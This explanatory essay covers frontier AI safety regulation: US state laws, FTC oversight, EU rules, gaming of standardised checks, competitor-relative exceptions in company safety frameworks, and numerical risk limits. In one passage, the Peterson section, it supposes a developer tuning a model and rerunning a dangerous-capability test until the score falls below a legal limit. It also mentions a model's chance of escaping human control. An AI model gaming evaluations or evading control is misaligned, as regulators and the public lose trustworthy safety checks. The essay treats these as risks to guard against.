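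Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set those thresholds itself. The closest thing to a general duty of care is a statement in the introduction to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

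Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise little. A company can easily break a commitment to withhold any model that passes a named test, but a commitment to "exercise sound judgment" is almost impossible to break. New York's wording leaves slightly less room for vagueness than California's, because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas the California analysis refers only to how the company "approaches" them. California's maximum fine is also small for companies of this size, at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with these duties.

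The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is one outsider that applies an open standard. Its founding statute, which predates modern AI by decades, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". When the FTC suspects a violation, it can demand documents and compel testimony.

The FTC can investigate an AI company without a compute threshold or a new law. But a company can't tell in advance from the words "unfair or deceptive" which safeguards the agency would consider adequate. The "deceptive" half of the standard is easier to predict, because a company can compare what it does with what it has told the public. A precise safety framework is therefore riskier for the company that publishes it, since the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception.

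### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues propose that governments begin with broad principles and write more detailed rules as they learn. An example of a principle is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule might require companies to follow a set procedure to test for particular dangerous abilities.

Schuett and colleagues argue that nobody yet understands the risks or the safety methods well enough to write most of the rules, and that a bad rule could stop companies from finding a better approach. Regulators can judge whether a company's approach is adequate, which is easier than designing one. They could ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. But Schuett and colleagues think governments can already specify the kinds of information companies must report.

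The argument depends on close supervision. Schuett and colleagues suggest outside audits and perhaps even regulators based permanently in the companies' offices. They assume that developers' commercial incentives conflict with the public interest, and admit that this could support either principles or rules, because a company might exploit a vague principle or satisfy a detailed rule while ignoring its purpose. They also assume that a handful of very rich companies can cope with uncertainty, which is probably true. But a company that large can also act first and settle what a vague standard requires, like the single large bank in Kotowski and colleagues' model.

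The American laws follow part of this plan. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. The reporting duties are already rules, as Schuett and colleagues recommended, while the safety duties are still principles. The laws mostly lack an official who reads safety cases and can reject them.

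The EU has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In July 2025 a group of experts completed a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. Markus Anderljung, one of Schuett's co-authors, was a vice-chair of the group. The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines of between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. Companies that sign also agree to define risk levels in terms of measurable abilities.

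Companies that sign the Code still choose those levels and decide which risks are acceptable, so the move towards rules has been mostly procedural. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) finds the Code unclear on whether a company may relax its safety measures because a rival's are weaker. The Code appears to allow this for security measures, such as protection against model theft, when similar models are freely available.

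Regulators can also make a principle more precise by explaining it in guidance, without changing the law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical software, to report any "serious incident", including one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death. Read broadly, "indirectly" could cover almost any death in which an AI system played some part. In September 2025, before the duty applied, the European Commission published draft guidance with examples. In one, a system misreads a medical scan, and a doctor who relies on it harms the patient. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final ruling on what "indirectly" means. But a hospital supplier can now compare its case with the examples, and the Commission can revise them without a new law.

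### When insiders learn the procedure

A detailed procedure can also become easier to abuse over time. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) studies governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. To make those decisions defensible, officials set standard criteria for whether a proposed action passes review or gets flagged. This limits discretion and exposes blatant abuse. But if a later government with bad intentions inherits the system, its staff can keep revising a proposal until it passes.

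In Peterson's model, the chance that such a government succeeds while staying within the procedure is

1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

where x is how widely the government uses the system, s is how standardised the review is (from 0 to 1), η is how much each of these helps an insider who keeps trying, and μ₀ is the vulnerability that would exist anyway. Standardisation makes open abuse less likely to succeed, but each further step helps less than the one before.

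To see the effect, suppose μ₀ is zero, ηx is 0.5, and the chance of successful open abuse is 0.6 × (1 − s)².

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the procedure succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 12% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 22% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 31% | 34% |
| 1 | 0% | 39% | 39% |

The first steps towards standard procedures greatly reduce the total risk, but the last steps increase it because little open abuse remains to prevent and insiders keep getting better at passing the checks.

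These figures are illustrative, and Peterson's result comes from a theoretical model without data. Peterson also concedes that clearer criteria can shrink the grey area in which insiders operate, which could weaken or remove the effect. The paper doesn't discuss safety laws for AI companies, but a company's staff could learn a regulator's checks in much the same way. If a law specified one test for dangerous abilities, a company could keep adjusting its model and rerunning the test until the score fell below the limit.

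Peterson's remedies make repeated attempts at abuse harder while keeping the records that let outsiders detect it. Governments can limit how many versions an official may submit, separate the people who review an action from those who carry it out, and make harmful decisions quicker to reverse. For an AI company, that suggests publishing the rule and the results but having an outside body hold the test questions.

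### A bar that moves with competitors

Company safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards. One such capability is giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that at least six of these explicitly or implicitly let the company take competitors' models into account.

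| Company | What could lower the bar, in the frameworks of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security |
| Meta | The disaster could happen without "this particular model" |
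| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open models, already give similar help |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools, possibly including other models, already give similar help |

Anthropic later broadened its exception. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, a serious risk from a rival without equivalent safeguards was enough. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI attached stricter conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's position, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

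The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another model without them. Williams and colleagues think this reasoning is sensible in principle but hard to apply. A company would have to know what its rival's model can do and what safeguards it has, some of which are secret. Even a company's own model can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not say for certain whether the model had passed a capability threshold.

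Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some risks. An attacker might not know about the weaker model, might find it harder to use, or might do more damage with both models together. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second careless company harms more people. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the danger. Williams and colleagues note that no airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

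The exceptions also make the frameworks less useful as guidance. Even an outsider who knows everything about a model can't predict whether its developer will release it, because the decision may depend on what another company does later. Terms such as "equivalent", "comparable" and "meaningfully" leave much to the company's judgment. California and New York require companies to follow their published frameworks, but a company that lowers its safeguards under one of these exceptions is arguably still following its framework.

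### Should a company name a number?

A risk threshold is more direct than a capability threshold because it limits the likelihood of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies didn't appear to have such limits, and none of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote from the six frameworks contains one.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators generally have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

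Koessler and colleagues argue that a numerical risk limit would keep attention on the harm society cares about. It would let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, whereas separate capability thresholds might tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. It would also stop a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result. Companies could meet the limit however they liked, so it wouldn't tie them to today's safety methods.

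The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack: forming the idea, acquiring the material, multiplying it, preparing it and releasing it. Suppose the combined estimate is one in 10,000, but each assessor could be wrong by a factor of three. If all five are wrong by that much in the same direction, the combined estimate is wrong by a factor of 243, so the true risk could be anywhere from one in 2.4 million to one in 41. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but people who work for the same company and read the same research may well make the same mistakes.

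Companies and regulators can't quickly correct such estimates from experience. A provider that forecasts its own approvals can check its forecasts against a hundred cases, but there haven't been a hundred AI-assisted biological attacks to check a risk estimate against. A binding limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates. Regulators disagree widely even about familiar dangers. Across industries and countries, the yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

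Koessler and colleagues accept most of this. They recommend that companies set a numerical limit, use it to help choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or commission more tests, but it would not automatically have to cancel the release. Even a quite uncertain estimate can be useful in this role, because the company has to explain why it went ahead.
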